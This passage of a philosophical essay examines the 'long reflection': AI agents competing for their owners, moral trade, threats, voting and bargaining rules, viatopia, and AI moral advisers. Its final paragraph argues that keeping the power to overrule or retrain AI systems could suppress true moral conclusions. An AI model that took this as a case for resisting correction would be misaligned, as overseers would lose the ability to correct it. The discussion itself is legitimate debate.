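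Alice and Bob could instead each hand the competition over to an AI system. The systems would earn money, fight if necessary and keep their owners safe, while Alice and Bob spent their time thinking and talking. Once they knew what they wanted, they would tell their systems how to use whatever the systems had won. Alice would not have to become ruthless to keep up with Bob, because her own efforts would hardly affect the result.

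If each faction had an AI that could keep pace with its rivals, factions would feel much less pressure to break a truce for fear of falling behind. But the AI systems would have to do what their owners wanted and be able to protect them. They would also have to compete equally well whatever their owners valued. Suppose Bob wants to fill the galaxy with people and Alice wants to leave it untouched. Bob's system can build factories on every planet it reaches and use them to reach more, while Alice's system would destroy what she values if it did the same. A race to the stars would also be irreversible, so Alice and Bob would still need a truce on launching ships.

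Christiano doubts that anyone could completely separate deliberation from competition, because both involve persuasion. Alice needs to hear Bob's arguments, but talking to her gives him a chance to mislead her or play on her fears. Each then has a reason to become cleverer as fast as possible, although both would rather take it slowly. They could agree on rules against manipulation, or think separately for a very long time. But while apart, either might decide to deceive the other when they met again. They could share records of their time apart, though Christiano expects any solution to be messy.

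Any such scheme would also favour some people over others. A ban on political advertising would hurt those with the most money to spend on it, and calmer debate would hurt those whose views are most persuasive in heated argument. These people could use their advantages to block the scheme before it took effect.

The competition would also affect any bargain between Alice and Bob. Suppose each values control of everything at 100 and control of half at 80. Before either knows who will win, an equal chance of everything or nothing is worth 50 to each, so both would agree to share. Once Alice's system has won, she would lose 20 by sharing. If they talk slowly while their AI systems compete at full speed, they may miss the chance to agree. Christiano suggests that they could quickly promise not to look at the result until they have worked out a proper agreement. He admits that some of his ideas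 are pretty weird.

### What competition corrects

Christiano shares the worry that without competition, nothing would weed out bad thinking. A community with terrible habits of reasoning may reach insane conclusions, and a careless person may build an AI that disobeys him. Normally such people lose influence to more careful people. If AI systems protected everyone's wealth no matter how badly the owners reasoned, huge resources could go to projects that nobody really liked.

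Dai replied that competition may be the main reason people reason as well as they do. He argued that modern standards of reasoning came from the European Enlightenment and spread largely through conquest, or because societies adopted them to avoid conquest and match their rivals' living standards. Without that pressure, standards might drift at random, as fashions in clothing do, because people use their beliefs partly to signal who they are. New technology can also unintentionally disrupt good reasoning habits, as he thinks cable news and social media have.

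As evidence of backsliding, Dai described local policy debates in which people judged arguments by the speaker's race or sex. He also said that several people close to him had become certain that the 2020 election was stolen from Donald Trump, including one he had thought sensible enough to trust with much of his money. He accepted that recent examples can't show that a society would never recover.

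Christiano saw little evidence of permanent backsliding. He noted that many scenarios in which societies backslide badly seem to depend on threats of violence and insecure property, both of which his scheme is meant to remove. Dai guessed that bad deliberation would destroy more than half of the future's potential value. Christiano guessed that people would lose 10 per cent through mistakes that the wisest people now alive could avoid, and another 10 per cent through harder ones. He thought the discipline of competition might halve the first loss. On his figures, giving up that discipline would lose about 5 per cent of the potential value, which would be worthwhile if competition would lose more than that by distorting people's values. If Dai is right, the loss from giving it up could be many times higher. Neither had data to support these figures.

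Some kinds of competition might correct mistakes without rewarding violence. Christiano would much rather see countries compete at being good places to live than at war. He was also inclined to restrict some of the binding commitments AI could make possible, because he mainly feared that people would lock in a mistaken view before they had time to abandon it. With such a restriction, a community could still change its mind after a century of bad reasoning.

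### Trading instead of agreeing

People who never come to share values may still be able to get most of what they want through moral trade. In the Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of Annie, who cares a lot about recycling, and Bob, who cares a lot about litter. If Bob agrees to recycle and Annie agrees to stop littering, both think the world is better, though neither has changed their mind.

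The gains from trade could be enormous in space. Suppose most people want a happy, free and prosperous society in the Milky Way and don't mind what happens beyond it, while a small group of utilitarians wants to create as much happiness as possible and so would like every galaxy. Suppose also that a million galaxies are within reach and the majority starts with 99 per cent of each. If the majority gives up its share of the other 999,999 galaxies in return for the utilitarians' 1 per cent of the Milky Way, it gets everything it wants. The utilitarians go from 1 per cent of what they want to 99.9999 per cent.

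This deal depends on the majority being indifferent to distant galaxies. If one group wants to fill every galaxy with people, the other wants to leave every galaxy untouched, and each owns half, then each can have half of what it wants. Trading can't improve on that, because every galaxy one group gained would be a loss to the other.

Trade would help if the groups cared most about different places. For example, half the galaxies might be especially beautiful and the other half rich in habitable planets. If preservationists placed 80 per cent of the total value in the beautiful galaxies and settlers placed 80 per cent in the habitable ones, trading would raise each group from 50 to 80 per cent of what it wanted.

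Two groups can also share the same resources if their goals are compatible. Suppose one group cares only about bliss and the other mainly about wisdom. A society whose members were 90 per cent as blissful and 90 per cent as wise as possible would give each group far more than half of what it wanted.

Similar values can be harder to combine than very different ones. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine two people who both care most about worship but worship different gods. Neither gains anything from a temple to the other's god, and nobody can worship both at once. Each might strike a better bargain with someone who cares mostly about the environment.

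Trade between people who all want as many resources as possible may achieve little, so it matters how much those with the correct moral view control at the start. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that few people today want anything on the scale of galaxies, and that those who do are unusually likely to be altruists. Their rough guess is that if 1 person in 1,000 were altruistic in the right way, such altruists would make up about 1 in 100 of the people with unlimited wants. But greater wealth and long reflection could give many more people unlimited wants, which would reduce the altruists' share.

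People can also gain by paying together for things they all want a little. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* defines a moral public good as something that many people want to exist for moral reasons, such as an end to factory farming. Suppose each person gains one point from a pound spent on herself and a thousandth of a point from every pound anyone spends on ending factory farming. A person acting alone will keep her money. But if 10,000 people each agree to give a pound, each gives up one point and gains ten.

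The same arithmetic gives a reason to spread wealth and power widely. If ten people with these preferences owned everything, a joint promise to give a pound each would gain each of them only a hundredth of a point, so they would keep their money. If there were more than a thousand owners, each would benefit from the promise. But each would gain even more by breaking it while everyone else paid, so they would need a way to enforce it. They would also have to want the same public good, so people who disagreed about settling the stars could not use this method to pay for either outcome.

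### Threats and concentrated power

If people were free to bargain, some would make threats. In an example from the Forethought essay, Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice threatens to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob gives her some of his resources. Whether Bob pays or refuses, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed.

Carrying out a few threats could cancel most of the good that trade achieves. Suppose people devote 99 per cent of all resources to flourishing lives and 1 per cent to carrying out threats that cause suffering, and each unit spent on threats does 100 times as much harm as a unit spent on flourishing does good. The harm would slightly outweigh the good. Even if nobody carried out a threat, people with good values could lose most of their resources to extortion because they would be less willing to make threats themselves.

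Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that every group would agree to a law against threats, or that such a law would last. A group with little to offer and great power to do harm would gain from keeping threats legal. The researcher Tobias Baumann has suggested a way to make threats less harmful. If Alice might threaten to hurt animals because Bob cares about them, Bob could come to care as much about preventing some harmless event, such as the making of a particular metal sphere. Alice could then threaten to make the sphere instead, and no animal would suffer if she did. But Bob might still have to give in to her demands, and it is hard to see how a human could sincerely adopt such a concern.

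Moral trade also requires that somebody with resources holds the correct view. Suppose 1 person in 1,000 would reach it after careful reflection. If ten people chosen at random held all the power, there would be only about a 1 per cent chance that any of them would reach it. If 10,000 people shared power, at least one almost certainly would. Rulers who had fought their way to the top would not be a random sample, so the chance might be even lower.

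Advanced AI could make honest trade easier by finding deals people had missed and making contracts impossible to break. It could also make threats more believable, since a machine can carry out a threat even when this no longer benefits the person who made it.

### Rules for making decisions

Some questions need a single answer for everyone, so people could not settle them through separate bargains. Under majority rule, 60 per cent of voters could ban something that they mildly dislike and the other 40 per cent value above everything else. For example, most people might find it distasteful to create minds that feel only bliss, while a minority thinks that creating them would be the best possible use of a galaxy.

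A two-thirds rule would let the 40 per cent block a new ban. But if the ban were already law, the same rule would stop even a later majority of 60 per cent from repealing it. The people who wrote the first laws would therefore have a lasting advantage. They could reduce it by requiring two thirds for irreversible steps and a simple majority for everything else, although people who wanted to settle the stars would object that the higher threshold applied mostly to them.

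Bargaining takes into account how much each side cares. The mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the agreement that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over what each would get without an agreement. Suppose settlers and preservationists are dividing 100 equally valuable galaxies. If they fail to agree, they will fight a war that leaves the settlers with 60, the preservationists with 20 and the other 20 in ruins. Nash's rule gives each side what it would have had after the war plus half of the 20 that would have been ruined, so the settlers get 70 and the preservationists 30.

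This division depends on each side's military power. Suppose the settlers built weapons that would leave the preservationists with nothing after a war, while the settlers still kept 60 galaxies. Peace would then save 40 galaxies, and the settlers would get half of them, for a total of 80. A side could therefore gain from an arms race even without a war. To prevent this, the founders could fix in advance what happens if talks fail, for instance that every galaxy stays untouched. But under that rule, the preservationists could get everything they wanted by refusing to agree.

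The timing of the bargain can matter just as much. Suppose a man and a woman are dividing 100 plots of space. One plot would give the man a comfortable life, which he values at 90 points. He would use any others for monuments to himself, which he values at a tenth of a point each. The woman wants to fill every plot with happy people and values each plot at one point. If they start with nothing and will get nothing without a deal, then under Nash's rule he gets one plot and she gets 99. If they wait until he already owns a comfortable plot that he'll keep whatever happens, the rule divides the remaining 99 equally. Waiting halves her share, although neither has changed their values.

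Moorhouse and MacAskill make this point about people who are already very rich. It is a reason to make some bargains early in a long reflection, before everyone's basic wants are satisfied. But at that stage, people would know less about what they valued and might bind their descendants to a bad deal. They could agree on a division of resources early and let each group decide later how to use its share.

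A voting rule that gives people what they want may produce a different result from one that pools their judgement about what is right. If 70 voters in 100 would benefit from settling the stars but 60 think it would be wrong, the first kind of rule would approve settlement and the second would ban it. Condorcet's theorem about the reliability of majorities applies only to the second kind. Ordinary voting may be a poor measure of both what people want and what they think is right, because one vote among billions almost never changes the result. A voter can therefore support whatever her friends admire without making herself worse off.

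### Ending the period

The participants would also need a rule for deciding when they had reflected enough. Under simple majority rule, a briefly popular movement could end the period. If people voted every 25 years, and such a movement had a 10 per cent chance of winning each vote, the period would last only about 250 years on average.

Norway's rule that two successive parliaments must deal with an amendment suggests a remedy, which is to require the same proposal to win several votes in a row. Most passing enthusiasms would fade before the last vote. If two votes were required, a passing enthusiasm would still almost certainly win both at some point in 10,000 years. Requiring three votes would reduce the chance to about 30 per cent, and requiring four to less than 4 per cent. A proposal with lasting support would be delayed by only an extra 75 years.

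This calculation assumes that support at one vote doesn't affect the next. A movement that took over the schools after winning its first vote could make the next three much easier to win. The rule would therefore have to keep the winners of each vote from gaining control of education, the press or vote counting.

High thresholds would bring back the veto that Hanson warns of. People could avoid part of this problem by ending the period in stages. After a thousand years, they might be confident enough to approve settling one nearby star but not sending a wave of colonies across the galaxy. This would fit Ord's view that people only need to be confident about the broad shape of the goal before each major change.

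### Keeping options open

MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* describes a "morally exploratory world", in which better norms and institutions would tend to win out over time. He proposes delaying events that could lock in values and letting different societies try different ways of living. Charter cities, which have their own laws inside a larger country, could host some of these experiments. China tested market reforms in Shenzhen before extending many of them elsewhere, and other cities could test socialist or environmentalist ideas. Free debate and fairly free migration would help people learn from the results.

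Such a world would need some permanent rules to stop one society from conquering the others and ending the exploration. MacAskill calls this the lock-in paradox, because people have to lock in some institutions to prevent a more complete lock-in of values. Those institutions might themselves be wrong. Migration would also reveal little about harm to animals or digital minds, which could not move away.

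In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill proposes a more general aim: viatopia, a society that is not yet ideal but is well placed to reach a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. He compares it to high ground from which lost travellers can survey the land. The long reflection is one possible version of viatopia.

He contrasts this with two other approaches. Utopians choose an ideal society and try to build it, but later generations have usually found their ideals appalling. "Protopians", a term from the futurist Kevin Kelly, solve the most urgent problems one at a time. MacAskill thinks the protopian approach isn't enough when superintelligent AI creates many problems at once, because people would have no way to decide between, say, hurrying to cure diseases and slowing down to become wiser.

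MacAskill provisionally suggests that a viatopia would have goods useful for almost any purpose, such as wealth, scientific knowledge, peace and a low risk of catastrophe. It would also keep many futures possible, encourage people to reflect on their values, and organise debate so that better arguments win. Its decisions would help people realise what they value, and it would be stable enough that nobody could easily overturn these arrangements. In other work on better futures, Forethought suggests making some commitments explicitly temporary, which would keep options open without requiring people to trust that every early decision was right.

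Dai objects that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better, so they can't simply design institutions that favour the better ones. He adds that most people seem to lack the mental capacity and the philosophical tradition to reflect well, and that AI might make matters worse. He thinks a solution would require a breakthrough in metaphilosophy (the study of what philosophy is and how to do it well) that is convincing enough for everyone to accept.

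That may be more than a viatopia needs. Rules against bribery and forgery improve trials even when people disagree on how to weigh evidence. A debate could also benefit from rules that both sides accept before they know which side the rules will help. But such rules only remove some known causes of bad conclusions. If Dai is right about status, people might follow every rule and still prefer the arguments their friends admire.

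The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue in *Liberalism Forever* (2026) that viatopia and the long reflection sound liberal in the abstract but could become illiberal in practice, because someone would have to decide which options to keep open and stop people from closing them. Salib and Goldstein propose adapting markets and democracy instead of inventing radical new institutions. Markets reward innovation and pool information, while democracies can correct mistakes and redistribute wealth peacefully.

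In an online discussion of MacAskill's essay, one commenter similarly proposed markets as a route to viatopia, with taxes on harmful side effects and laws against monopoly. Another replied that an efficient market can leave one person with a wonderful life and billions in misery, since efficiency means only that nobody can gain unless someone else loses. The first commenter agreed that much would depend on redistribution.

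A bigger problem for a long reflection is that existing institutions do little to prevent profitable but irreversible steps. If a company wanted to send settlers to another star and most voters approved, the ships would leave, and no later vote could bring them back. Salib and Goldstein could answer that a democracy can pass a narrow ban on launches without reorganising society around a debate about value. This would be close to Ord's preference for the fewest binding rules.

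Liberal institutions might also need new protections. According to an interview summary in Forethought's *ForeWord*, Salib and Goldstein think advanced AI could make autocracy more competitive. Rulers now need human officials and soldiers, who can demand something in return for their loyalty. A ruler with loyal AI systems in both roles could ignore everyone else.

### AI advisers

AI might help people reflect, as well as competing and trading on their behalf. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect AI systems to settle many factual disputes and expose many errors in reasoning. An AI adviser might also run something like Gloor's imagined experiment, simulating billions of ways one person could reflect, each lasting millions of years.

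Knowing the results might not change what that person wants. In an essay for Forethought on how long the long reflection would take, Stefan Torges argues that AI can speed up learning but not "becoming". A would-be settler might learn that most simulated versions of herself gave up exploring and still feel just as much like an explorer.

People may also choose advisers who never challenge their basic views. Politicians already appoint advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to act on it, not whether it is mistaken. An environmentalist could tell her AI to assume that untouched worlds matter most, and a religious believer could tell his to reason only within his faith. Both would become better informed and better at defending their positions, but might be no closer to agreement. MacAskill told Wiblin that he favours AI systems with some concern for society, which could help users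 reflect without promoting a particular moral view. But the users who most need to question their values might choose a more agreeable system if they could.

In an interview with Fin Moorhouse for Forethought, Dai doubted that AI will become good at philosophy as quickly as at science. AI systems learn best from huge amounts of data or from fast, easily obtained feedback. A computer can check whether a program runs, but nobody can check an answer about the value of untouched worlds in the same way. Systems might therefore become very good at inventing technology and persuading people while remaining poor at moral reasoning. They could even slow philosophy down with bad arguments that sound convincing.

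More arguments would not necessarily make conclusions more reliable. If every argument had three plausible replies, and each of those had three more, the twentieth round would contain about 3.5 billion replies. Someone has to judge which lines are worth following, and philosophers already disagree about arguments they have all read. Dai fears that people would give up and let AI systems draw the conclusions. The systems might also give different people different answers, and he asks what answers Elon Musk gets about philosophy from Grok, his company's AI model.

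However, Dai has also noted that AI could speed up philosophy more than science, because philosophers don't have to wait for experiments as scientists often do. He would prefer to pause AI development now and use the time to make future systems better philosophers. Others would rather pause once AI can help with the work.

Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, gives perhaps a 60 per cent chance in *Can AI do philosophy?* that people could in principle build AI systems that find the right answers to important moral questions. He argues that people can recognise better philosophy than they can produce, so human philosophers could train a system that reasons slightly better than they do. That system would help to train a better one, and so on. The graders would judge the quality of the reasoning, whether or not they agreed with the conclusion.

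Errors could build up over generations. If each generation had a 95 per cent chance of choosing a successor that was better, not just more persuasive, ten generations in a row would all choose well only about 60 per cent of the time. Adelstein also concedes that an ideal Kantian and an ideal utilitarian might be equally good philosophers, so greater skill might not lead to a single view.

Another plan, from the researcher Carl Shulman, would test different ways of reasoning on questions with known answers. One group of AI systems might rely on intuitions about particular cases, while another relied on simple general principles. People would compare them on mathematics, science and forecasting, then ask the most successful systems about ethics. This would help if good reasoning is much the same in every subject. But two systems could be equally good at physics and still start from different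 intuitions about whether it is good to create happy people, and no experiment in physics would show which intuition was right.

Adelstein would put more trust in answers that systems trained by different methods agreed on. Their agreement would be weaker evidence if they had all learned from the same human writing, because they could share its prejudices. It would mean more if the systems had started from very different assumptions and abandoned some of them for reasons that people could follow.

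If people let AI systems make the final decisions, they would also have to choose whether to keep the power to overrule them, a question Adelstein and Moorhouse discussed in another interview for Forethought. That power would let people correct bad decisions, but also reject true conclusions because they seemed strange. This might even happen during training, if developers kept changing any system whose moral views seemed weird to them. If Kant's contemporaries had been able to build such systems, they would probably have treated one that recommended votes for women as faulty and trained it to stop.
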